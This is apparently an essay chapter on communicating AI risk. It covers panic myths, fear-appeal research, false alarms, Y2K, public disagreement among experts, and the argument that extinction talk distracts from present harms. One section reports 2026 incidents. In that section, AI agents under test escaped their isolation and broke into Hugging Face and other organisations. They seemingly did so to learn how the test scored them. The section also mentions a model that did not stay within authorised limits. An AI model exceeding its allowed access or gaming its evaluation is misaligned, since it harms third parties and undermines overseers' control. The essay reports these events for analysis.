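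People can also ask Çelen and Kariv's question outside the laboratory. Before the next generation of AI systems appears, a worried person can write down which results would lower their estimate of the risk and by how much, and an unworried person can do the same for results that would raise theirs. If someone can't name any such result, their belief no longer depends on what the systems do. Scoring each group's predictions over several years would provide more evidence. A group that follows the evidence should sometimes find progress faster than it expected and sometimes slower, and its estimates should move both up and down.

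The most direct test of whether a group's agreement comes from evidence would be to give the same evidence to outsiders who have no reason to please the group. If they studied it for long enough and came to agree, the group's agreement would look much more like a response to evidence. The 2022 tournament came close to this test. It gave superforecasters months with the experts' arguments and rewarded them for accuracy, but they remained far less worried than the experts. The arguments therefore do not persuade every capable person who studies them, and the experts' agreement needs some further explanation. For example, the experts may have had technical knowledge that the superforecasters lacked, or they may have been selected from people who were already worried. But the superforecasters were a small community too, and their low estimates need explaining just as much.

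## Panic, complacency and preparation: how the public responds to warnings

People who have honestly estimated a danger must still decide what to tell the public. Some say little because they expect panic. Others worry that people will not take a warning seriously, or that if nothing happens after it, they will ignore the next one. Researchers have studied these reactions for decades in fires, storms and health campaigns, and have found that some of the most common beliefs about how the public reacts are wrong.

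### Why mass panic is rare

In the 1950 film *Panic in the Streets*, officials try to stop an outbreak in New Orleans while hiding it from the city and the press. Palladium's *The Myth of Panic* (2021) finds the same story in every disaster film since: experts discover a catastrophe and have to deal with it secretly, because a frightened public would do more damage than the catastrophe.

Sociologists who study real disasters hardly ever find that the public panics. Clarke (2002), in *Panic*, quotes E. L. Quarantelli, a co-founder of the Disaster Research Center at the University of Delaware, who could think of only "a very few marginal instances" of panic in nearly 700 field studies. Clarke acknowledges that crowds do occasionally stampede, and that nobody has surveyed disasters fully enough to say exactly how rare panic is.

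One of Clarke's examples is a 1977 fire that killed 165 people at a Kentucky nightclub. Roughly 1,200 people were in the main room when staff told them to leave, and most queued calmly at the exits. Some screamed and pushed when the smoke and flames reached them, but they did not attack the people in front. Clarke thinks that panic probably caused none of the deaths, and that more people would have escaped if they had felt alarmed sooner.

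Even the most famous panic, in which a 1938 American radio play about a Martian invasion supposedly sent listeners fleeing from their homes, may not have happened. Quarantelli (2001), in *The Sociology of Panic*, points out that only 12% of the audience even partly believed the play was news, and that the stories of flight came from sensational press reports. A Swedish station later broadcast a fictitious bulletin about an accident at a nuclear plant. Other media were reporting widespread panic within an hour, but researchers who surveyed the audience found that fewer than 10% had believed the broadcast, fewer than 1% had acted on it, and nobody had fled.

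According to *Common Misconceptions about Disasters*, people do sometimes panic, but usually only when they think that they are about to be trapped in a confined space, that the escape routes are closing, that flight is their only chance, and that nobody can help. People with no hope of escape, such as the crew of a sunken submarine, tend not to panic. A warning about AI meets almost none of these conditions, since the danger is not minutes away and there is nowhere to flee.

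This evidence is about whether people flee, mostly in the hours around a disaster. It gives officials good reason not to expect stampedes, but it is much less useful for predicting the other reactions that count as panic here, such as fatalism, violence and rushed policy, which could develop over years of hearing that extinction is near.

### Officials who fear panic

Officials often act as if the films were accurate. In *Elites and Panic*, Clarke and Chess (2008) distinguish three forms of what researchers call elite panic: people in power fear panic in others, cause it, or panic themselves. Their examples include the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States, and they call their argument "evocative, not definitive".

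Fear of panic does harm when it leads officials to withhold a warning. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, representatives of the operating company did not tell the public, or even government officials, how serious the situation was. Clarke reports that they were trying to limit panic. He also describes how the US Army, while destroying its chemical weapons, maintained that none of the chemicals could escape. When mustard gas and sarin did escape, the Army announced that there had been no danger. Researchers at the University of Arizona found that many people did not trust the Army's promises. If a dangerous leak occurs, some of these people may not believe instructions that could save them.

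An AI company that finds an alarming fault in its own system faces the same temptation to stay quiet, and it also has commercial reasons to do so. Fear of public panic is a convenient reason to give because it makes secrecy look considerate. The company may have a better reason if a full description of the fault could help someone exploit it, but it could then withhold the technical details and still announce that the fault exists.

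Talk of panic can also shift blame from the people in charge to the public. In 2001 about 130 people died in what the press called a stampede at a football stadium in Ghana. Clarke notes that the police had fired tear gas into a crowd of some 30,000 and that the exits were locked. People who call a proposed AI law a panic reaction may be right, but they still have to show that the danger is small or that the law would not reduce it.

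### How fear turns into action or denial

People seldom panic when they hear frightening news. In 1992, the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model to explain how they respond instead. In this model, people make two judgements, one after the other.

People who hear a warning first judge how bad the threat would be (its severity) and how likely it is to affect them (their susceptibility). If either seems low, they lose interest and do nothing. If both seem high, they become afraid and ask whether anything can be done. Their answer depends on whether they believe that the recommended action works (response efficacy) and that they can carry it out (self-efficacy). A smoker may be sure that giving up would prevent cancer but equally sure that they could never manage it.

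The second judgement determines how people respond to the fear. People who think they have a workable remedy try to control the danger, for example by giving up smoking or getting vaccinated. People who think they have none try to control the fear instead. *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy* describes this as resisting the message to reduce their perceived exposure to the threat. They may decide that the speaker is exaggerating, avoid the subject, or conclude that nobody can do anything.

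Suppose someone hears Yudkowsky say on the radio that AI will kill everyone unless governments ban further development. The threat could not be more severe, and if the listener finds the argument convincing, they will feel susceptible to it too. They must then judge whether every important country would obey a ban, and whether writing to their representative would bring one any closer. Someone who answers no to both has a strong motive to dismiss the warning as science fiction. On Witte's account, dismissing it is a way to stop feeling afraid, and people can do so without examining Yudkowsky's argument. A worried person can misuse the model by treating all disbelief as a defence against fear, when many sceptics, including LeCun, have reasons that deserve an answer.

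### What experiments with frightening messages have found

Psychologists have tested such messages, which they call fear appeals, in hundreds of experiments. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 127 articles covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. Each experiment compared people who received a frightening message with others who received a milder one or none. On average, the frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour towards the recommendation by 0.29 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.35.

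This effect is modest. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who received the frightening message would be closer to its recommendation about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the message had no effect.

The results support Witte's claim that fear appeals work better when they offer a remedy, but give much less support to the other half of the account, the popular belief that fear without a remedy makes people do the opposite. Messages that told people that they could act, or that acting would work, had an average effect of about 0.43, compared with about 0.2 for messages without any such statement. Even the messages without one moved people in the intended direction on average, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired overall. The results varied a good deal, however, and some individual samples did move the wrong way.

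In the 21 samples that allowed a comparison, messages with a high level of fear worked about as well on average as those with a moderate level. The estimate was imprecise, so a moderate benefit or harm from the added fear remains possible. The messages worked better when they asked for something people could do once, such as getting vaccinated, than when they asked for a lasting change of habit.

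*Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) later examined the two kinds of remedy separately. It combined 158 comparisons with 19,736 participants and found a similar overall effect of 0.31. Messages had more influence when they explained that the recommended action works. Telling people that they were capable of it added nothing detectable, although only one of the 84 manuscripts had tested that kind of reassurance separately. In a small group of the experiments, everyone received a frightening message and only some people also received a convincing remedy. The remedy raised intentions and behaviour by 0.79 standard deviations, far more than fear alone achieved in either analysis.

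These experiments mostly concern people's choices about their own health, and people find it easier to say they will do something than to do it. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured whether people got vaccinated, and in that study the frightening message made no difference. Reducing the risk from AI is harder than getting vaccinated, because no individual can do it alone and it depends on agreement between countries, including China.

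People who warn about AI can still learn from this to spend less time making extinction vivid and more time explaining why a particular measure would work. "Ban or bust" does include a remedy, but many listeners will think it impossible. Independent tests before a company releases a powerful system are easier to believe in, though Yudkowsky would object that this does not make them sufficient. A speaker who chooses the remedy that audiences like best may recommend one that fails.

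Reassurance can also fail, but later than alarm does. Alarm without a remedy is weak from the start because listeners cannot act on their fear. Reassurance without evidence can work very well for years because people are glad to stop worrying, and the speaker faces no consequences until something goes wrong. The public then discovers that it has no protection and no reason to trust the people now offering instructions. The Army's promises about chemical weapons had this effect after relatively small leaks. Optimists can avoid this problem by stating the evidence for their reassurance and what would change their view. "Current systems cannot do this, and these tests would show it if they could" is better than "there is no reason for concern" because the tests give the speaker a chance to withdraw the reassurance in time.

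In the fear-appeal experiments, one message supplied both the threat and the remedy. The results therefore apply better to messages from people in the middle, such as Bengio and Hinton, who offer both, than to a debate in which Yudkowsky describes the threat and Narayanan and Kapoor the remedies. Supporters of pluralism might hope that such a debate would also give the public both halves of an effective message, but the people who offer the most familiar remedies tend to deny that the threat is so large.

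### When a warning comes to nothing

A warning can also weaken later ones. The evacuation alarm in Carnation, a small town in Washington State, has gone off by mistake many times. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* describes how the mayor drove to the evacuation site each time and found that nobody else had come.

Tornado warnings are useful for studying how false alarms affect the public's response because they are frequent and about three-quarters of them are false. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 killed and injured more people in areas where a higher share of warnings had been false. After controlling for other differences, a one-standard-deviation increase in that share was associated with 12–29% more expected deaths and 14–32% more injuries. The harm from extra false alarms was about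 as large as the benefit from longer notice, so the weather service could not save lives simply by warning more readily.

That study inferred people's behaviour from the casualties. Researchers who asked people directly got mixed results. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) found that a county's actual rate of false alarms predicted whether people took protective action, but not how common they thought false alarms were. People are unlikely to be reacting directly to a rate they misjudge, so they may be picking up habits from their neighbours, or the counties may differ in some other way. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019) surveyed 4,162 residents of the south-eastern states and found that the actual rate predicted neither what people did nor how common they thought false alarms were. People who believed that false alarms were common were,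 if anything, more likely to take shelter.

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, studied the question in a laboratory, where they could control the number of false alarms. According to PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015), 354 students played the part of a company that keeps a town's roads free of ice. Salting the roads cost $1,000 a night. Not salting them cost nothing if the night stayed mild and $5,000 if it froze. Some students received advice on when to salt.

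Given these figures, good advice will often be wrong. Salting is worth its cost whenever the probability of frost is above $1,000/$5,000, or 20%. Recommending salt when the chance of frost is 25% is therefore sound, even though there will be no frost three times in four. In the experiment, 64% of the normal recommendations to salt were false alarms. When LeClerc and Joslyn raised the rate to 68%, the students trusted the advice less, followed it less often and made less money. Lowering the rate slightly did not help, and very low rates also led to worse decisions, presumably because an adviser who rarely gives false alarms will miss some frosts. Showing the students the probability of frost improved their decisions more than reducing the false alarms did.

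Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% and urges costly precautions has, by their own estimate, a 90% chance of looking wrong. They will keep more credibility if they have said "10%" all along than if they have said that disaster is coming. Pessimists who leave out the number to sound more urgent risk losing trust that they may need later.

Nobody can build a track record of predicting human extinction, so people judge forecasters by their smaller predictions. In 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a language model that was very weak by today's standards, because it feared misuse. It released the model later that year and reported no strong evidence of misuse, and critics still cite the episode as a false alarm. Forecasters can avoid such embarrassments by never giving a date or describing a specific harm, but then the public can't tell how good their forecasts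 are.

### When the experts disagree in public

Pluralists want the public to hear from several experts, which means people will see those experts contradict one another. *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) examined 48 experimental studies of how people respond when they learn that a scientific finding is uncertain, and found that the effects depended on the kind of uncertainty. Expressing it as a range or a probability had either a good effect or none. But presenting it as a conflict between scientists never had a good effect, and most of the findings of lower credibility or weaker belief came from studies of this kind.

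Telling people about uncertainty or disagreement seems to do little damage. In an experiment by Gustafson and Rice (2019), with a sample that resembled the American population, uncertainty usually made no significant difference and disagreement occasionally had a small negative effect. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) combined 43 articles and found that disagreement made people's attitudes less favorable by 0.12 standard deviations but did not affect how credible they found the source. It also found a similarly small drop of 0.15 when the uncertainty was given in numbers, which conflicts with the earlier review. The advice to give a probability is therefore better supported for decisions about frost than for attitudes to science in general.

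How experts present their disagreement can also affect trust. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes research on an alleged link between aluminium and Alzheimer's disease. People trusted the source less when half the experts asserted the link and half denied it than when all agreed that the matter was uncertain. But other studies in the same review found that readers sometimes trusted scientists or doctors more after reading about doubts.

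Televised debates about AI usually follow the first pattern, with one guest who expects extinction and another who calls it fantasy. The same guests could often begin with a joint statement, for example that no one has yet shown how to control a system much more capable than people, and that they disagree about whether anyone will build one soon. The audience would then hear both sides acknowledge the uncertainty before they argued. It would also learn what they disagree about, which is not clear from two competing values of p(doom). Beginning with agreement would not justify hiding a disagreement, since the public would lose more trust if people discovered it later.

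### The computers that did not fail in 2000

Warnings are hardest to judge when people have acted on them. Many older computer programs stored years as two digits and would therefore treat 2000 as 1900. Engineers warned that billing, banking and power systems might fail at the turn of the century, and governments and companies spent several hundred billion dollars, by common estimates, on finding and fixing the fault. As the date approached, some officials worried more about how the public would react than about computer failures. Clarke reports that Alan Greenspan, chair of the US Federal Reserve, feared that people would rush to withdraw their money, and that John Koskinen, who led the US government's preparations, called overreaction "one of the biggest remaining problems".

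The public did not panic on 1 January 2000, and very little broke. Many people concluded that the experts had exaggerated. Others concluded that the repairs had worked. A quiet New Year is almost useless for deciding between them, as an invented calculation shows. Suppose you had thought it equally likely that the fault was serious or trivial. If it was serious, thorough repairs gave a 90% chance that nothing much would happen. If it was trivial, nothing much would happen in any case. The quiet New Year should then lower your probability that the fault was serious only from 50% to

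0.45 / (0.45 + 0.5) = 0.47.

Systems that nobody repaired provide much better evidence. If a serious fault would have left an unrepaired country with only a 20% chance of a quiet New Year, and that country had one, your probability that the fault was serious should fall from 50% to 17%. Critics of the spending pointed out that Italy and other countries that had done far less also had few failures. Defenders replied that those countries depended less on old programs and bought much of their software from companies that had already repaired it. Some systems did fail, including a hospital computer in Sheffield that miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received wrong results from a screening test for Down's syndrome. The fault was therefore real and could hurt people, but some of the money probably went on systems that would have been fine without repairs.

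If preparation for AI risk succeeds, it will be hard to prove that it was necessary. A company that prevents a disaster by delaying a dangerous model will lose revenue, and sceptics will be able to call the delay a false alarm because there will be no disaster to prove them wrong. People who want credit for prevention have to collect evidence beforehand, by recording what the system did in tests and what they expected it to do after release.

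### Public concern about AI

Many people were already uneasy about AI before the events of 2026. In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey, half of American adults said the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, compared with 37% in 2021. Only 10% were more excited than concerned. In a Gallup survey the same year, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development.

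Neither result looks like panic. It is ordinary to want rules for a product, and people want them for cars and medicines too. But the figures are weak evidence of support for any particular measure, since it is easy to tell an interviewer that you favour safety. The vaccination studies suggest that there may be a large gap between holding such an attitude and acting on it. The questions were also broad. Someone who is concerned about AI in daily life may be thinking of their job or their children's homework. Other experiments have tested whether stories of doom distract people from such worries.

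Pew also surveyed AI experts in 2024 and compared them with the public. The experts were far more hopeful about AI's effect on the country, but more than half of each group worried that the government would not regulate it enough. The two sides in the dispute between Ethics and Alignment also agreed about a next step despite disagreeing about the technology.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Violence is the form of panic that critics of doomers fear most. After someone attacked the home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, in April 2026, people argued over whether those who predict extinction shared the blame. Whether the attacker acted out of fear of AI is for a court to decide. Whatever it finds, the dispute raises the broader question of what a speaker owes to the rare listener who might respond to a warning with violence.

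The case against people who warn of AI catastrophe is that someone who truly believes a company is about to kill everyone may conclude that almost anything is justified to stop it. A frightened person may not see that violence against an executive would make it harder for peaceful critics to get a hearing without reducing the danger, since the company and its rivals would carry on.

Mill considered a similar case in *On Liberty*. He thought people should be free to publish the opinion that corn dealers starve the poor, but that the law may punish someone who says it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. On this view, a book that predicts extinction is legitimate even if it frightens people, but sincere belief does not protect a speaker who gives out an executive's address or praises an attacker. Language that treats opponents as murderers falls between these cases, and people can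 reasonably ask each other to avoid it without asking anyone to lower their estimate of the risk.

Research on fear appeals can't settle how much such language contributes to violence, because it measures average effects across thousands of ordinary listeners, and the danger comes from perhaps one in a million. Witte's model does suggest a precaution. If fear becomes harmful when people see nothing useful to do, speakers can give frightened listeners a better way to act on their fear by describing a lawful and believable remedy. This is a guess, since no fear-appeal experiment has measured violence, but the precaution takes little effort and would make the warning more persuasive anyway.

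### The alarm of September 2026

The warnings of 2026 followed events that the public could check. In July, OpenAI was testing AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test scored them. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported.

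In early September the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and warned that AI could kill all humans, according to NDTV. In Witte's terms, people had heard about the severity of the threat for years, and the incidents now made it seem more likely to reach them. The incidents should change some estimates of the risk, because experts disagree about whether AI systems will remain controllable tools, and these systems had crossed boundaries that their developers thought were secure. But the incidents do not show that AI will cause extinction. An agent that breaks into a website to learn how a test is scored is far from being able to defeat humanity, and the developers stopped it. A resignation is weaker evidence than the incidents, unless the person who resigns reveals something that outsiders did not know.

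Some reactions were preparation in the strict sense. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some training for two weeks, and in September it paused training and other uses of its most capable models until it had more safeguards. Reuters reported at the end of September that the company had also shelved the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. These measures kept systems with known faults from doing more damage while engineers worked on them. The August pause came before Coxon resigned, so it was a response to the incidents rather than to his warning.

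Other proposed measures would count as preparation if companies and legislators carried them out. On 12 September Amodei called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, and Anthropic committed to this. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. How much the evaluators reduce the danger will depend on what they are allowed to see, whether they can publish it, and whether anyone has to act on it. OpenAI's call for mandatory national rules, which Reuters reported on 9 September, is also so far only a request for a law. New York already has a law, the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. The state settled its terms by April 2026, before the summer's incidents, which shows that legislators can prepare without a sudden alarm.

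The accord that Donald Trump and six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September is harder to classify. According to the Associated Press, it provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. An audit can be excellent preparation, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so it is mostly symbolic until auditors begin work. Two weeks earlier, Axios had reported Trump's view that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. That view offers reassurance without evidence, because the public has no way to check it or to tell when the reassurance is no longer justified.

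Fear may have played a part in all of this, but an audit is not a panicked response. The nearest thing to rushed policy was Sanders's demand that month for an immediate pause to all AI development. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.12% would call that demand a panic reaction, while someone who puts it at 20% would say it came years late.

Delays like OpenAI's will be as hard to judge afterwards as the Y2K repairs. If GPT-6.1 Astra is never released, nobody will see what it would have done, and people who thought the alarm exaggerated will have no reason to change their minds. OpenAI could give them a reason by letting outsiders examine the tests the model failed.

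## Whether several concerns compete for attention or add to preparation

Present-harms critics want society to deal first with the damage from AI systems already in use, such as those that companies use to screen job applicants and police forces use to identify suspects. They argue that talk of extinction makes this less likely, and the journal *Nature* endorsed this "distraction argument" in a 2023 editorial. Companies and police forces went on using these systems while the press covered the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face and the researcher who resigned from Anthropic.

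### The steps of the argument

Someone can accept the argument and still think extinction is possible. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) take long-term risks seriously but think that extreme positions, hopeful or fearful, weaken the governance of AI. They wrote the paper for AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated decisions.

The argument has four steps. The public, the press, legislators and funders can give AI only so much attention in a year. Talk of extinction takes some of that attention. Much of the attention it takes would otherwise have gone to discrimination, surveillance and other present harms. Efforts against those harms then get less money, the laws against them are weaker, and more people suffer from them.

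Attention is limited and extinction gets some of it, but it is doubtful that this attention would otherwise have gone to present harms. People who read about extinction might otherwise have read about discrimination, tax or football. A frightening story can also bring new readers to the subject of AI. Suppose a newspaper prints 20 articles a month about AI, all on present harms. After a famous scientist warns of extinction, it prints 30, of which 9 are about extinction. The share on present harms has fallen from 100% to 70%, but their number has risen from 20 to 21.

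Concern about one AI risk could distract from another in people's own worries, in news coverage, or in institutions such as legislatures and funders. Little can be inferred about one of these from evidence about another. For example, someone may worry about discrimination as much as ever while their newspaper covers it less, and a regulator may keep investigating it regardless.

### Whether worry runs out

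The psychologist Elke Weber proposed in the 1990s that people have a "finite pool of worry", so that when they worry more about one threat they worry less about others. Her theory, which was meant to explain why concern about the environment rises and falls, would support the argument at the level of individuals. Later research found that concern about climate change fell during the recession that began in 2008, as the theory predicts.

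The COVID-19 pandemic was a much harsher test, because it gave nearly everyone a large new worry within weeks. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues surveyed 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, during lockdown, for *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change* (2021). On three of four questions about how serious climate change was, the average answer did not change significantly. On the fourth, about the threat to "you and your family", it fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. People also became very slightly more convinced that climate change is real. Asked which was the bigger threat to the future of the world, 55% chose climate change and 33% chose COVID-19.

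The same people may have talked about climate change much less. Evensen and colleagues found that the share of British tweets containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% in its first six months. Tweets containing "covid" made up only about 1.5% of the total. If those tweets had displaced every other topic in proportion, the share for climate would have been about 0.143%, so people had lost interest in tweeting about it. *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change* (Spisak, State and colleagues, 2022) found that Facebook users in the United States shared 80% less material about climate change as the virus spread in spring 2020. Sharing recovered briefly that autumn, during record wildfires.

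*Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) measured attention and worry separately in the United States, Italy and China. As people paid more attention to COVID-19 and worried about it more, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry about it less. People may therefore have a limited pool of attention but not of worry.

Some evidence points the other way. Marginal Revolution's *The finite pool of worry* (2022) quotes a study of tweets from 2019 to 2021, which found that posts about climate change contained less fear and anger when COVID-19 cases and deaths were high. The study presents this as support for Weber's theory. But the people who kept posting about climate change may differ from those who stopped, so calmer tweets don't necessarily mean that the public was less worried. The surveys have a weakness too, because the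 British respondents lived through climate protests and news of Australian wildfires between the two interviews, which could have raised their worry as much as the pandemic lowered it.

In an experiment that CU Boulder (2020) describes, people who briefly focused on an environmental risk found it more frightening and more worth reducing. If this effect holds over years, a danger that nobody mentions will eventually seem smaller, even though worry persisted through the first months of the pandemic.

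### Hoes and Gilardi's experiments

Because extinction and discrimination are both dangers of AI, they might compete for attention more closely than a virus and climate change do, or worry about one might spread to the other. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this directly in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

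In each experiment, participants read five headlines with short introductions about either existential threats from AI, its immediate harms, or its benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone the same across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how large the impact would be.

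The headlines about existential threats raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. If the distraction argument were right about individuals, the same headlines should have lowered the ratings of immediate harms. The table shows the difference between those ratings and the ratings of people who read nothing. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the number of hypotheses in the study.

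| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Effect of existential headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| Capability | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

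Six of the seven estimates are above zero, though only one is statistically clear. The exception is a fall of 0.42 points in the expected impact of immediate harms, which just misses the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. This fall looks like distraction but did not recur in the larger third experiment. A small effect on some people remains possible because the two experiments differed. Half the participants in the second were British, and each participant rated one randomly chosen harm of each kind, while those in the third rated all of them. Whatever they had read, participants in the third experiment thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them.

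These results are strong evidence that a few frightening headlines don't make people stop caring about discrimination, but weaker evidence about the effect of years of such headlines. Participants could also rate every danger highly, whereas a voter or donor often has to choose. Hoes and Gilardi also had some participants rank the dangers and offered them a petition, but their short article concentrates on the ratings. The comparison group read nothing, so the experiments show that reading a story about extinction does not reduce worry about present harms. If an editor prints that story in place of one about present harms, readers still miss whatever the other story would have taught them.

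Oddly, the participants expected roughly the same impact from existential catastrophes as from immediate harms, although human extinction would be worse than any biased hiring system. Perhaps they answered the question about impact without imagining the outcome in detail. For *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) surveyed 400 American voters and 120 machine-learning researchers, only 1.5% of the researchers they had invited. Their result was more intuitive, as both groups thought existential outcomes less likely than economic or ethical harms but much more damaging. Gruetzemacher and colleagues conclude that policy should balance its efforts across all the kinds of risk. Their survey shows that such a policy might satisfy people, but not that it would do the most good.

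### What the news covers

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) examined news coverage from 27 countries and found that societal risks were the most common, followed by legal and rights-related risks, risks to people's thinking, and unsafe content. Existential risks came fifth of six, ahead of only environmental risks, which suggests that extinction has not crowded present harms out of the news. The sample included no reporting on AI risks in Latin America.

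Journalists also seem more interested in present harms than researchers are. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compared news articles with the research papers behind a large catalogue of AI risks kept at MIT. Malicious use was the second most common category in the news and the third in the papers. Misinformation, which ranked seventh in the papers, was also more prominent in the news.

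A count of articles can still miss a problem, because the few articles about extinction may be the ones on the front page. Hoes and Gilardi cite research on British headlines in which alarming coverage of AI often involved existential themes. A count also cannot show what editors would have printed if they had not covered extinction. A better test would compare the number of articles about, say, wrongful arrests from facial recognition before and after the extinction statement of May 2023, and check whether any fall was larger than the fall in other technology news.

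### Money and law

The most careful study of the argument at the level of institutions is a philosophical paper, *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025). It collects versions of the argument from the press and reconstructs them as two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they ask to regulate themselves, helps companies turn public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems. The second is that these effects distract from the harm AI does today. Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect has happened, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

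Investment certainly grew. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023. But the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, and it probably caused much of the talk of extinction too. Executives are prominent in policy discussions, but they were prominent in debates over tobacco and energy as well, where they usually played the dangers down. As for turning discussion towards the future, companies also have to deal with present harms that damage their brands. In February 2024 Google withdrew an image generator that had produced biased pictures, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff in a memo that the bias was "unacceptable". (Whether companies gain from talk of extinction is a separate dispute about motives.)

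The evidence about legislation comes mostly from 2024. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI also addressed present harms, including bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs.

Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the claim of distraction is largely unsupported. They grant that some distraction could occur, because resources are limited and priorities sometimes differ. For example, someone worried about bias might want a company to spend time removing prejudice from its training data, while someone worried about loss of control might think that useless. A single memo from Pichai is also weak evidence of how companies usually behave. Swoboda's co-author Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling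 for a pause and is on the side accused of causing the distraction.

Events since 2024 have not settled the matter. In September 2025 Newsom signed a narrower successor to the bill he had vetoed. The new law requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. A few weeks later he signed a law to protect children who use companion chatbots. California's legislature evidently had time for both subjects, though nobody knows what else it might have passed. The critics could cite Britain, where the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and concentrated its work on threats such as weapons, cyber-attacks and crime. Some people complained that the institute had dropped its work on bias. An institution can therefore replace one concern with another, but the government's stated reason was national security, not the risk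 of extinction.

Some legislators also accept the distraction argument. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee called fears of an apocalypse exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from nearer threats such as cyber-attacks and disinformation. The article argues that this position still overlooks people in poorer countries, because neither talk of apocalypse nor the usual list of immediate harms describes what AI may do there. One of its examples is Kenya, which suffered misinformation campaigns even before language models.

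The evidence about money is the weakest. Swoboda and colleagues rely on a 2023 analysis which found that organisations working on AI ethics continued to receive funding, but those organisations might have received more if nobody had mentioned extinction. Testing this would require knowing what each donor would have funded instead. Coefficient Giving, which has roots in effective altruism, might well have spent its AI money on pandemics or malaria. In that case, the people who missed out would be those at risk from these diseases, and a study that compared only the two kinds of AI funding would overlook them. One kind of AI research is more likely to displace another in a university department or government research council with a fixed budget for AI.

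### How one concern can help another

Price (2024) argues in *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to *Nature*'s editorial, that people can care about both kinds of risk, since good regulation has to deal with both and decisions made now limit later choices. He also appeals to a rule from safety engineering that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. By that rule, *Nature*'s editors needed very strong evidence to dismiss the danger, and in his view they didn't have it. The rule is a good reason to keep discussing extinction, but it helps much less with dividing a budget, because a danger can be too serious to ignore and still deserve less money than another.

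The dangers may also be connected. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, suggest that some harms already under way make a catastrophe more likely without causing one directly. A war between great powers has this effect because it might lead the countries involved to build or use terrible weapons. Competition between states over AI could make such a war more likely and discourage precautions. Surveillance gives governments more power over their citizens, which might help a dictatorship become permanent. If so, someone who campaigns against police surveillance also slightly reduces the risk of existential catastrophe. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen offer this as a hypothesis and do not estimate the size of the effect.

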